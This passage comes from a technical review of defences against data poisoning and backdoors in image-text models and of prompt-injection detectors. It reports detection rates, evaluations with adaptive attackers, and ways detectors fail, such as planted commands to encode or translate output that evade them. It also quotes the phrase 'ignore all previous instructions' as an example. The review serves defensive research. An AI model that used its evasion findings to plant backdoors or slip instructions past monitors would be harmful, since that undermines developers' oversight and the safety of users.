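Next, TraceGuard chooses one ranking whose top examples also have high counts, and decides how far down it to go. For each candidate fraction $p$ of the corpus, the contrast $c(p)$ is the average count inside the top fraction minus the average count outside it. Among fractions with a contrast of at least 1, the filter selects

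$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; p\,(c(p) - 2).$$

The multiplication by $p$ favours larger sets, and the subtraction of 2 penalises sets that grow by taking in ordinary examples. Here is an invented corpus:

| Fraction selected | Average count inside | Contrast | $p(c(p)-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5 | 4.08 | 0.042 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.78 | 0.078 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.75 | −0.050 |

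TraceGuard would choose 5% as a provisional list, which the filter then tries to improve. If an uncommon phrase recurs in the list, the filter can replace the list with every example in the corpus that contains the phrase. If no phrase qualifies, it looks for a small group at the top of a ranking, followed by a sharp drop in the feature's value. It removes the alternative with the greatest contrast, or the provisional list if no alternative qualifies.

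This last stage raised recall from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4% on MP-Nav, an attack that links one concept to another while keeping each image-text pair plausible. Extending the provisional list could not have done both.

However, the procedure always removes some data. If no candidate fraction has enough contrast, the filter removes the smallest one, 1% of the corpus.

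### The comparison on 19 attacks

The table shows recall on nine of the attacks, followed by averages over all 19.

| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 32.0% | 100.0% |
| MM-Poison (mismatched pairs) | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
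| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 100.0% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 74.7% | 100.0% |
| Shadowcast | 0.0% | 14.0% | 100.0% |
| MP-Nav | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Mean recall, all 19 | 36.5% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| Mean FPR, all 19 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 5.4% |

The fourth filter, Detect-CLIP-Backdoor-Samples, judges examples by how densely others surround them. Its mean recall was 7.4%.

Filtering by CLIP score works very well when the caption is plainly false. It caught 97% to 100% of the poison in the patch, targeted and mismatched-pair attacks, and TraceGuard could hardly improve on that. It caught none of the poison from Shadowcast and MP-Nav. The typical Shadowcast pair matched slightly worse than the typical clean pair, but almost none of the poison was among the worst-matching 5% of pairs, which the filter removes.

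VDC caught 32% of the targeted poison but also discarded 31% of the clean pairs in that corpus, so it did no better than random removal. On MP-Nav it discarded 23% of the clean pairs and none of the poison, which shows that filtering out bad captions can help an attacker whose poisoned pairs are well captioned.

TraceGuard had the best or joint best recall on 17 attacks, and its recall never fell below 90%. Its false positive rate varied more, reaching 16.2% on BadMLLM. Some attacks in the average posed little danger. Without any defence, CorruptEncoder succeeded in 0.02% of attempts and CBV in 4.4%, so detecting their poison is weak evidence of protection. The comparison comes from TraceGuard's developers, although they kept its settings the same for every attack.

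### A conflict over BadCLIP

In the comparison, CLIP score detected 97.7% of BadCLIP's poisoned data at a false positive rate of 3.6%. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues on how features change with an attack's strength, CLIP score detected only 2% at a false positive rate of 5%. They write in their appendix that BadCLIP's captions stay natural in the second experiment, but they do not explain the difference between the two results.

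The undefended attack succeeded about 70% of the time in both experiments, which suggests that they used the same poison and that different captions don't explain the gap in detection. Captions would otherwise be the obvious explanation, because CLIP score should catch pictures with false captions and miss those with true ones. Training results also support the high detection figure, since BadCLIP's success rate fell by 69.5 percentage points after CLIP-score filtering, which would be very unlikely if the filter had missed most of the poison.

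The conflict affects how far one can trust the feature experiment, where no single TraceGuard feature caught more than 28% of BadCLIP's poison. It doesn't affect the broader finding about plausible pairs, because CLIP score did badly in both tests against the four other attacks in that experiment.

### When the remaining poison is enough

A filter protects a model only if the poisoned data it misses is not enough for the attack to succeed. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned data from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0% after filtering.

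Li and colleagues repeated the experiment while choosing exactly what to remove:

| Removed from the corpus | ToxicTextCLIP success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Everything TraceGuard flagged | 91.7% |
| Only the poison TraceGuard flagged | 79.0% |
| All the poison | 1.6% |
| Random clean examples | 94.4% |

The missed poison, less than a tenth of the total, was enough for the attack to keep working. Removing clean examples may have helped the attack, perhaps because less clean data remained to counteract the poison. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

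Which poisoned examples a filter misses can matter more than how many, so recall alone doesn't show how much a filter weakens an attack. CLIP-score filtering and VDC caught almost the same share of ToxicTextCLIP's poison, 93.7% and 93.8%, but CLIP-score filtering cut the attack's success by 46 points, while VDC made no difference.

Against other attacks, TraceGuard's choice of which examples to remove clearly helped. BadCLIP++ still succeeded 88.8% of the time after the same number of examples were removed at random. After TraceGuard's removals it succeeded 4.2% of the time, about the same as after removing all the poisoned examples and nothing else (5.6%).

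Results can also differ between runs. After filtering, TokenSwap succeeded 39.2% of the time in the main comparison but only 6.3% in a later controlled run. This gap, which Li and colleagues do not explain, is a reason to repeat the training before declaring a corpus safe.

Even accurate filtering can make a model worse at its ordinary task. On Shadowcast, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 69.7% when the researchers removed only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had found. Those examples may also have taught the model something useful, since their captions were true. Some other defences did far more damage. RobustIT, which changes how the model trains, cut the success of a backdoor called VL-Trojan by 96.6 points but also cut normal performance by 92.4 points. TraceGuard cut the backdoor's success by 96.1 points and normal performance by 1.2.

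### Attackers who know the filter

Li and colleagues then gave attackers full knowledge of TraceGuard and let them adapt three attacks. The table shows selected results, averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | TraceGuard recall | Success without filtering | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100.0% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, adapted | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |
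| BadCLIP++, original | 100.0% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, one adaptation | 1.0% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| BadCLIP++, another adaptation | 100.0% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| MP-Nav, original | 100.0% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav, one adaptation | 75.0% | 3.9% | 0.8% |

BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav became less effective when they were changed to evade TraceGuard's filter. One version of BadCLIP++ evaded the filter almost completely but lost most of its effectiveness, and the versions that stayed effective did not evade it. This is what one would expect if TraceGuard measures something that the attack depends on.

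The adapted version of Text-Guided Backdoor hid most of its poison from the filter and was, on average, at least as strong as the original. Its success rate varied widely between runs, so the apparent increase in strength is uncertain, but the filter's recall clearly fell. If the researchers had tested only the other two attacks, they might have concluded that evading the filter always weakens an attack.

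### Other poison rates and mixed attacks

In the main comparison, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poison when it made up about 0.3% of the corpus. When Li and colleagues varied the poison rate in a second test, TraceGuard missed all the poison at each of the four nonzero rates below 5%, although it discarded 10% of every corpus. At 20%, it caught all the poison and lowered the attack's success from 99.2% to 4.0%.

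No reason is given for why the filter succeeded at a poison rate of 0.3% in one test but failed at low rates in the other. The second test drew new samples of clean and poisoned examples, so detection may depend on which examples surround the poison. A higher poison rate did not always make detection easier. For another attack, Concept-Guided Backdoor, recall fell from 100% at a poison rate of 10% to 3.4% at 20%.

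Mixing several attacks in one corpus gave similarly erratic results. When BadCLIP++ shared a corpus with a patch backdoor, TraceGuard caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.7% of the patch poison. With two more attacks added, it caught less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison and at least 90% of the rest. The filter selects a single list to remove, so any poison not on that list stays in the corpus.

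### Corpora with no poison

TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of three corpora that contained no poison, and 20% of a mixture of clean sources. The amount it removes therefore does not indicate whether anyone has attacked the corpus.

The filter removed 41% of the mixture's examples from CC3M, a web dataset, but only 6% of those from one part of COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions. A developer who combined such sources could end up with a very different mixture than intended, and might not notice if they looked only at the total.

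### A different encoder

All the figures above depend on one public version of CLIP, which supplies the encodings. Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests with four others and changed nothing else. They list recall for each attack, and averaging their figures gives the following:

| Encoder used by TraceGuard | Mean recall, 19 attacks | Recall on BadCLIP++ | Recall on MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
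| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP RN50 | 67.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 61.7% | 100.0% |
| SigLIP Base | 28.1% | 10.3% | 0.0% |

A drop this large is evidence against the idea that poison leaves a trace any good encoder will show. The pathway may exist in every case, but the filter's fixed rules seem to work much better with one encoder than with the rest. A developer facing an unknown attack cannot test which encoder works best without knowing which examples are poisoned. Running several encoders and removing everything that any of them flags would catch more poison but also discard more clean data. With OpenCLIP, for instance, TraceGuard caught all of MP-Nav's poison but discarded 53% of the clean examples.

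The computing time is modest for an offline filter. On a corpus of about 592,000 examples, the measured steps took between three and four hours. If time grew in proportion to size, the same steps would take three to four months on LAION-400M with the same hardware, though a developer could split the encoding across more machines. Nobody has shown how well the method detects poison at that scale.

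### Using the suspicious model as evidence

A developer who has already trained a model on suspect data can use the model itself to look for poison. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, did this for image classifiers. They gave each training picture two scores, one from a public CLIP model and one from the suspicious classifier after five epochs of training:

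$$S^{\mathrm{CLIP}}_i = -\log p_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad S^{\mathrm{Model}}_i = -\log p_{\mathrm{Model}}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A score is high when the model assigns a low probability to the given label $y_i$ for the picture $x_i$. The label may be false if CLIP gives it a low probability. If the suspicious classifier gives the label an unusually high probability so early in training, it may have learned a trigger, which is simpler to learn than a whole class of objects. The second score can therefore help detect clean-label backdoors, which a caption-matching filter would miss.

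The method flags a picture as poisoned if it is in the highest 10% on the CLIP score or the lowest 10% on the other score. It then uses CLIP's predictions to guide further training, so that the classifier keeps what it learned from the clean pictures and unlearns the labels of the flagged ones. Because the cutoffs are fixed percentages, the method flags at least a tenth of the data even when nobody has poisoned it.

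On CIFAR-10, the defence tested by Xu and colleagues cut the average success rate of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised accuracy on clean pictures from 91.7% to 93.2%. It added less than three minutes of work. Five attacks adapted by attackers who knew about the defence succeeded 78% to 100% of the time before it and at most 2.4% of the time after it. Eight other defences left average success rates between 20% and 46% against the 11 original attacks.

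The defence fails when neither score exposes the attack. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, CLIP was right 13.4% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits. One attack still succeeded every time, but two others succeeded in 0.1% and 8.6% of attempts because the suspicious classifier's own score could expose them. The defence can work even when CLIP's accuracy is low, as long as it is clearly better than chance. When the researchers added noise until CLIP's accuracy on a dataset of small ImageNet pictures was 7.5%, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time.

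Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, also use the fact that classifiers learn triggers quickly. They add a small side branch to the network during training. The branch tends to learn the trigger first, while the main network learns the ordinary classes. The developer then deletes the branch. Like the CLIP-guided method, this method relies on the trigger being simpler than the rest of the data, and gives no obvious protection against poison without a trigger.

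### Detecting triggers in use

Other defences leave the backdoor in the model and try to recognise inputs that would set it off. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) follows an input through the layers of an image classifier. At each layer, it ranks how close the input's activations are to those of other pictures in the class that the model finally predicts. A picture of a basketball should be close to other basketballs at most layers, while a picture of a dog with a trigger that makes the model predict "basketball" starts elsewhere and has to move towards them.

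Mo and colleagues' earlier version, TED, gave every layer equal weight, and adaptive attacks could blur the difference between clean and triggered inputs. TED-LaST gives more weight to the layers where the difference is clearest. They report precision (the share of flagged inputs that contain a trigger) above 90% and an F1 score above 85% against every adaptive attack they tested, on three image datasets.

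Given those figures, recall could be as low as 74%, and precision would be lower in practice if triggers were rarer than in the tests.

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* presents CleanSight, a defence for VLMs. Attention determines how much each part of the input affects a model's next step. In a VLM with a backdoor, a trigger in the picture draws attention away from the user's words. CleanSight measures the balance of attention between picture and text in the middle layers, where the model combines them. If the balance is far from its usual level, CleanSight suppresses the parts of the picture that receive abnormal attention, and the model can still answer.

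CleanSight's developers tested it on LLaVA against backdoors trained to evade either its detection step or its suppression step. They combined three evasion strategies with three kinds of trigger, making nine attacks. Without CleanSight, the attacks succeeded between 52.7% and 100% of the time. With it, seven never succeeded, and the other two succeeded in 4.2% and 7.4% of attempts. CleanSight detected at least 92% of the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged between 0% and 8% of clean ones.

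The test is demanding in that these attackers could change the model's training objective, which someone who only places pictures on the web cannot do. But the main experiments poisoned half of the training data, far more than an outsider could usually supply. At a more realistic poison rate of 1%, the three ordinary versions of the attacks succeeded 57% to 100% of the time without the defence and at most 2.7% of the time with it. At 0.1%, the backdoors did not work even without a defence.

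CleanSight lowered the success rate of all three attacks from 100% to zero on Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and performance on ordinary questions fell by at most 2.6 points. The triggers in all these tests were in the picture. A model poisoned by Shadowcast needs no trigger to answer wrongly about an ordinary photograph of Trump, so CleanSight would have nothing unusual to measure.

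## Whether detectors learn the attack or the dataset it came from

A detector can pass a test without learning to recognise attacks in general. Suppose a developer trains one on jailbreak prompts from one public collection and harmless office emails from another. The detector may memorise phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" and miss the same demand when it is worded differently. It may learn that text with email headers is harmless, because every email in the training data was, and miss an instruction hidden in an email. It may also learn that words such as "password" and "bypass" indicate an attack, and block an article about computer security.

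These three failures need separate tests. Testing a detector on attacks with new wording shows whether it has memorised phrases. Testing it on a dataset left entirely out of training shows whether it relies on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the attack. Testing it on harmless text about security shows whether it relies on alarming words. A random split can miss all three failures because the test items come from the same sources as the training items.

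### One detector, two tests

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much a random split between training and test data overstates a detector's performance. The paper combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails, tables or the output of other programs. The harmless texts include office emails from the energy company Enron and ordinary questions to chatbots. For the tests, the paper merges two datasets of password attacks, leaving 17 datasets. Six of these contain only attacks, and five contain only harmless texts.

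Fomin's detector runs each text through Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and records the 4,096 numbers in the model's final layer at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin shuffles all the texts, splits them into five parts, trains the detector on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has served as the test. The detector has therefore trained on other texts from nearly every dataset in the test. In the held-out-dataset test, he trains the detector on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one, repeating this for each dataset.

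AUC (short for AUROC) is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The detector's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets held out of training, so it ranked about 4 in 1,000 pairs wrongly in the first test and 88 in 1,000 in the second.

| Language model | Cross-validation AUC | Held-out-dataset AUC | Reported gap |
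|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The AUCs in the table give 16.9 points for the last gap, a small inconsistency in the paper. For every model except Llama, Fomin chose which layer to read by its held-out accuracy, so those models' held-out results may be slightly too favourable.

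Six of the datasets come with an official test set. For these, he also compared the Llama detector's accuracy with and without training examples from the same dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
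| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples, so small differences between them mean little, but larger ones could matter in practice. All the Enron emails are harmless, so every error is a false alarm, and the FPR rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company that installed this detector without training it on office email might see it flag about one ordinary message in six.

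Datasets with only one label make shortcuts especially easy, because any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. But these datasets do not explain the whole gap, since held-out accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless texts.

Part of the drop in AUC may come from the way Fomin pools the scores. A different trained detector scores each held-out dataset, so the pooled AUC compares scores from different detectors, whose scales may not match. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. But the detectors also separated attacks from harmless texts poorly within some datasets. On BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, the AUC was only 0.655.

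### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin then trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a text came from. It was right 89.1% of the time with the activations that the Llama detector uses, and 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activations as a larger set of features, in this case 131,072, of which only about 47 are active at any token. These results show that the information needed to recognise the dataset instead of the attack is available to the detector, but not that the detector uses it.

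To look for shortcuts, Fomin checked whether each feature kept its weight when he removed a dataset from training. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Here are two invented features in a detector trained on three datasets:

| Feature | Weight with all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
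|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text tells the model to disregard its task | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| The text has the layout used in dataset C | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The first feature's lowest weight is 1.8, so its retention is 1.8 divided by 2.0, or 0.90. The layout feature's weight falls to 0.1 without dataset C, so its retention is 0.1 divided by 2.0, or 0.05.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as common in attacks as in harmless texts, so a developer who checked only how often each feature appeared would have taken them for signs of an attack.

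A feature with low retention may still identify a real attack. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password attacks, so a feature that detects requests for a secret password could lose most of its weight without Mosscap. Retention also tends to fall as researchers add datasets, because it is a minimum.

When Fomin deleted the shortcuts he had found on Llama, the average AUC on the mixed datasets fell by only 0.1 points, because other features supplied similar information. So he does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

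Another of his experiments tests more directly whether the detector learned a type of attack. He left out all the datasets of one type at once, and compared the accuracy with the accuracy when only the tested dataset was missing:

| Type of text | Only the tested dataset left out | All datasets of that type left out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in outside content | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
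| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |

Training the detector on other collections of harmful requests helped it recognise a new one. For hidden instructions and jailbreaks, training on other collections of the same attack hardly helped on average. Removing the other two collections of hidden instructions from the training data even raised accuracy by 9.9 points on LLMail, a set of malicious emails.

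### Remedies that did not close the gap

Researchers have developed several methods to make classifiers rely less on the source of their training data. Fomin tried seven, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in held-out performance |
|---|---|
| Train the detector to hide which dataset a text came from | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
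| Weight datasets by the inverse of their size | −1.0 points |
| Weight datasets by the inverse square root of their size | −0.5 points |
| Give each type of attack equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Balance attacks and harmless texts | −0.1 to 0.0 points |
| Delete low-retention features (Gemma) | +0.7 points |

Removing the directions that identify a dataset did more harm than removing 16 random directions, which changed the result by only 0.02 points. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a collection of instructions hidden in the output of other programs. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information needed to detect an attack. This is plausible because a request for a password is both a sign of an attack and a good clue that the text comes from Mosscap.

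Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better-tuned versions might help. The result is mainly a reason for developers not to assume that a standard correction has solved the problem.

Fomin works for Zenity, a security company that may benefit if customers distrust existing detectors. His main result doesn't depend on that interest, because it lowers the score of a detector he built himself, and he used public datasets and released his code. His comparison with other companies' products needs more caution. He claims that his detector catches more hidden instructions than Meta's PromptGuard 2 at the same false positive rate (FPR), but in the paper's appendix, PromptGuard 2 catches 37.3% and his detector 20.5% at an FPR of 0.4%. His detector does beat LlamaGuard, another Meta product, catching 60.4% to LlamaGuard's 27.4% at an FPR of 3%.

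### False alarms and misses caused by alarming words

*PIDS-Bench* tests whether detectors mistake harmless text about security for an attack. Its main collection has 35,000 texts, and its builders kept all paraphrases of a text in the same part of the split. In the ordinary test, one detector had an F1 score above 0.98, so it caught nearly all the attacks with few false alarms. Yet it wrongly flagged about a third of the 872 harmless security-related prompts from outside sources. The builders chose these prompts to be difficult, so the false-alarm rate in everyday traffic would probably be lower.

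A better threshold would not have solved the problem. The researchers looked for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher and flagged no more than 10% of the outside prompts. They trained three kinds of detector five times each, and no threshold met both conditions in any run. Even at the best thresholds, the average false positive rate on the outside prompts was between 23% and 28%.

The form of a prompt had the largest effect on false alarms. Harmless text built like an injection triggered them whatever its source, though the source had a smaller, separate effect. The way the main collection was built may have contributed to the false alarms. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased all the harmless texts in it, whereas about half of the attacks came from public datasets, apparently in their original wording. A detector could have learned to treat GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign of safety, which would make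 it more likely to flag harmless text in any other style.

Relying on alarming words also causes missed attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of PromptGuard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 1% of harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept it fixed on other kinds of text. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

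In a controlled experiment, Biswas varied the wording of an instruction and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The detectors' scores depended on harmful wording, not on whether someone had planted an instruction in a document. All three detectors confidently passed hidden commands to encode the answer, write it in emoji or translate it. These commands take control of the output without alarming words. Biswas then ran the planted instructions on two open language models and found that the detectors had let through most of the instructions that worked.

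He also measured how sure the detectors were when they missed an attack. If $M$ is the set of missed attacks and $p_i$ the score of attack $i$, the severity is

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} (1 - p_i).$$

Two missed attacks with scores of 0.001 and 0.003 give a severity of 0.998. In the experiments, severity was always between 0.99 and 1.00, so a company could not find the missed attacks by having people review borderline scores. However, severity depends partly on the threshold, because every missed attack scores below it. A threshold of 0.01 guarantees a severity above 0.99.

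Calibration error, the usual measure of confidence, can hide this problem. It compares a detector's scores with how often the texts really are attacks. For PromptGuard 2 on documents with harmful instructions, calibration error was 0.06 over all documents, which looks good, but 0.91 over the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so completely failing to recognise them could add at most about 0.07 to the overall error.

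### The best detector depends on the test

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared simple word-based detectors, neural networks and hand-written signals of an attack, such as an attempt to redefine the model's role. They trained on three splits of the data and tested on several kinds of unfamiliar text. Neural networks did best overall, but no detector was best in every setting, and a word-based detector remained competitive on a test with hard negatives. The hand-written signals helped a little in some settings, mainly when the detector had to keep false alarms very low.

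Changing the type of text can even reverse the ranking of two detectors. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied planted instructions that wait for a condition, such as the user saying "thanks". On ordinary documents, at a false positive rate of 1%, PromptGuard 2 caught 52.7% of these instructions and PIShield caught 13.4%. The researchers then tested both detectors on the text that an AI agent receives from its tools. The attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time without a detector, 22.7% with PromptGuard 2 and 9.7% with PIShield.

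A general language model can judge each text without being trained on a particular dataset, but the results depend on its instructions. Fomin tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. With one set of instructions, the model caught 11% of hidden attacks with a false positive rate of 1.4%. With another, it caught 93% with a false positive rate of 18.9%.

### Detectors that kept working on new data

Some detectors lose much less on unfamiliar data. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise whether an instruction conflicts with a higher-priority one. If an operator tells a coding assistant to avoid infinite loops, a user's request for code without them agrees with that instruction, while a request that says the code may contain them conflicts with it. The two requests use almost the same words, so a search for suspicious phrases would not separate them.

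AlignSentinel uses the language model's attention, which measures how much each token of the new text draws on each token of the higher-priority instruction. The simpler of its two versions averages these measurements over all pairs of tokens. A small network then classifies the text as containing a conflicting instruction, a compatible one or none. Because the detector compares the new text with the higher-priority instruction, it may depend less on the wording of the attacks in its training data.

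Jia and colleagues trained the detector on examples generated with GPT-4o, then tested it on two outside benchmarks. One of these, IHEval, includes user requests that break rules set by the operator and instructions hidden in the output of tools. The simpler version of the detector missed 10% to 16% of the rule-breaking requests, depending on the language model, and wrongly flagged 2% to 8% of compatible ones. It had missed at most 2% of comparable attacks in its own benchmark. It did better on the hidden instructions, missing none on two language models and 3% on a third. The more elaborate version made fewer errors on IHEval.

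The other benchmark, OpenPromptInjection, hides one task inside another. On 100 examples, the simpler version of the detector missed no attacks but had a false positive rate of 3% to 15%. The more elaborate version lowered that rate to 0% to 6% but missed up to 5% of attacks. These results are good evidence that the detector learned something beyond its training set, although 100 examples are too few to measure low error rates precisely. Zero misses in 100 attacks is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

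Szczepaniak and colleagues built their own detector, DeFuse, for the instructions that wait for a condition. It scores overlapping windows of 15 words and flags a document if any window scores above the threshold. They generated the attacks from lists of sentence patterns, opening phrases, condition words, triggers and commands. In each of ten trials, they used 70% of the entries in every list for training and the other 30% for testing. Every part of each test attack was therefore new to the detector. DeFuse caught 88.0% of the test attacks, with a false positive rate of 4.7%.

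This rules out simple memorisation of the attack phrases, but the same generator produced both sets. The researchers did not hold out the attackers' goals, and the harmless emails in training and testing all came from Enron. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well detection works on attacks written by someone else.

The tests differed greatly in how much was new to the detector:

| Test | New to the detector | Shared with training | Result |
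|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin's Llama detector, held-out datasets | Source, format and sometimes the type of attack | Some harmless prompts that appear in several datasets | AUC of 0.912, down from 0.996 |
| AlignSentinel, IHEval rules | Source and style of the operator's rules | Conflicts between a user and an operator | 10% to 16% of attacks missed |
| AlignSentinel, OpenPromptInjection | Source and tasks | Conflicts with a higher-priority instruction | No attacks missed, FPR of 3% to 15% |
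| DeFuse, new components | Wording of every part | Generator, goals and source of emails | 88.0% recall, FPR of 4.7% |

The AlignSentinel rows are for its simpler version. The table cannot show which method is best, because no two detectors were run on the same test. Testing AlignSentinel and DeFuse with Fomin's held-out-dataset test would give a fairer comparison.

DeFuse also shows that a detector can fail on a new dataset without having learned a shortcut. Szczepaniak and colleagues set its threshold on Enron emails and tested it on four other collections of text. When they cut every document to 100 words, it caught all the attacks and had a false positive rate between 5.5% and 8.5%. When they used full-length documents, the false positive rate was 46.0% on Wikipedia articles and 83.9% on government reports.

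Longer documents have more windows, and each window is another chance of a false alarm. If each of $N$ windows independently has a false alarm probability $p$, the probability that at least one flags the document is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ at 1% and 402 windows, about the number in a 2,000-word document, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%. DeFuse still ranked attacked documents above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99 on every collection. A threshold that adjusts for document length could therefore remove many of these false alarms, but it would not help a detector that had learned the wrong feature.

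### Attackers who respond to the detector

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Testing on a held-out dataset cannot replace testing with adaptive attacks, because the people who wrote the held-out attacks were not trying to evade the detector being tested. A real attacker can also keep trying. If a detector misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it.

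An attacker may not need to know how a detector works to evade it. Biswas used a program with no access to the detectors' internals to rewrite known attacks as innocuous prose, and the detectors missed nearly all of them. He also checked which rewritten attacks still worked, because some did not.

Jia and colleagues optimised attacks against the simpler version of AlignSentinel. Its miss rate rose from zero to 5–8%, but the attacks' success rate without a detector fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. This suggests that evading AlignSentinel weakens an attack, but the search took only 50 steps per attack, and a more persistent attacker might do better. Neither Fomin nor Szczepaniak and colleagues tested their detectors against adaptive attackers.

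### What carries over to images

These studies all concern text, so their error rates do not apply to images, but image tests can go wrong in the same way. The yoga photographs among MPIDetector's clean images were nearly enough to identify the label, just as the source is enough when a dataset contains only attacks. The perfect score in the ARGUS tests, where all the pictures came from one dataset, resembles Fomin's cross-validation result more than his held-out one. Filters for image-caption pairs also react to the source of the data, as TraceGuard did when it discarded far more examples from one clean source than from another.

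Developers could use existing attacks to test an image detector on a dataset left out of its training. For example, they might train it on the ARGUS panels and the malicious pop-ups from WAInjectBench, then test it on web pages with WebInject's faint pixel patterns. Each source would need its own matching clean images. Repeating the test with a different source left out each time would show whether the detector had learned to recognise planted instructions or only the panels, pop-ups and pages in its training data.
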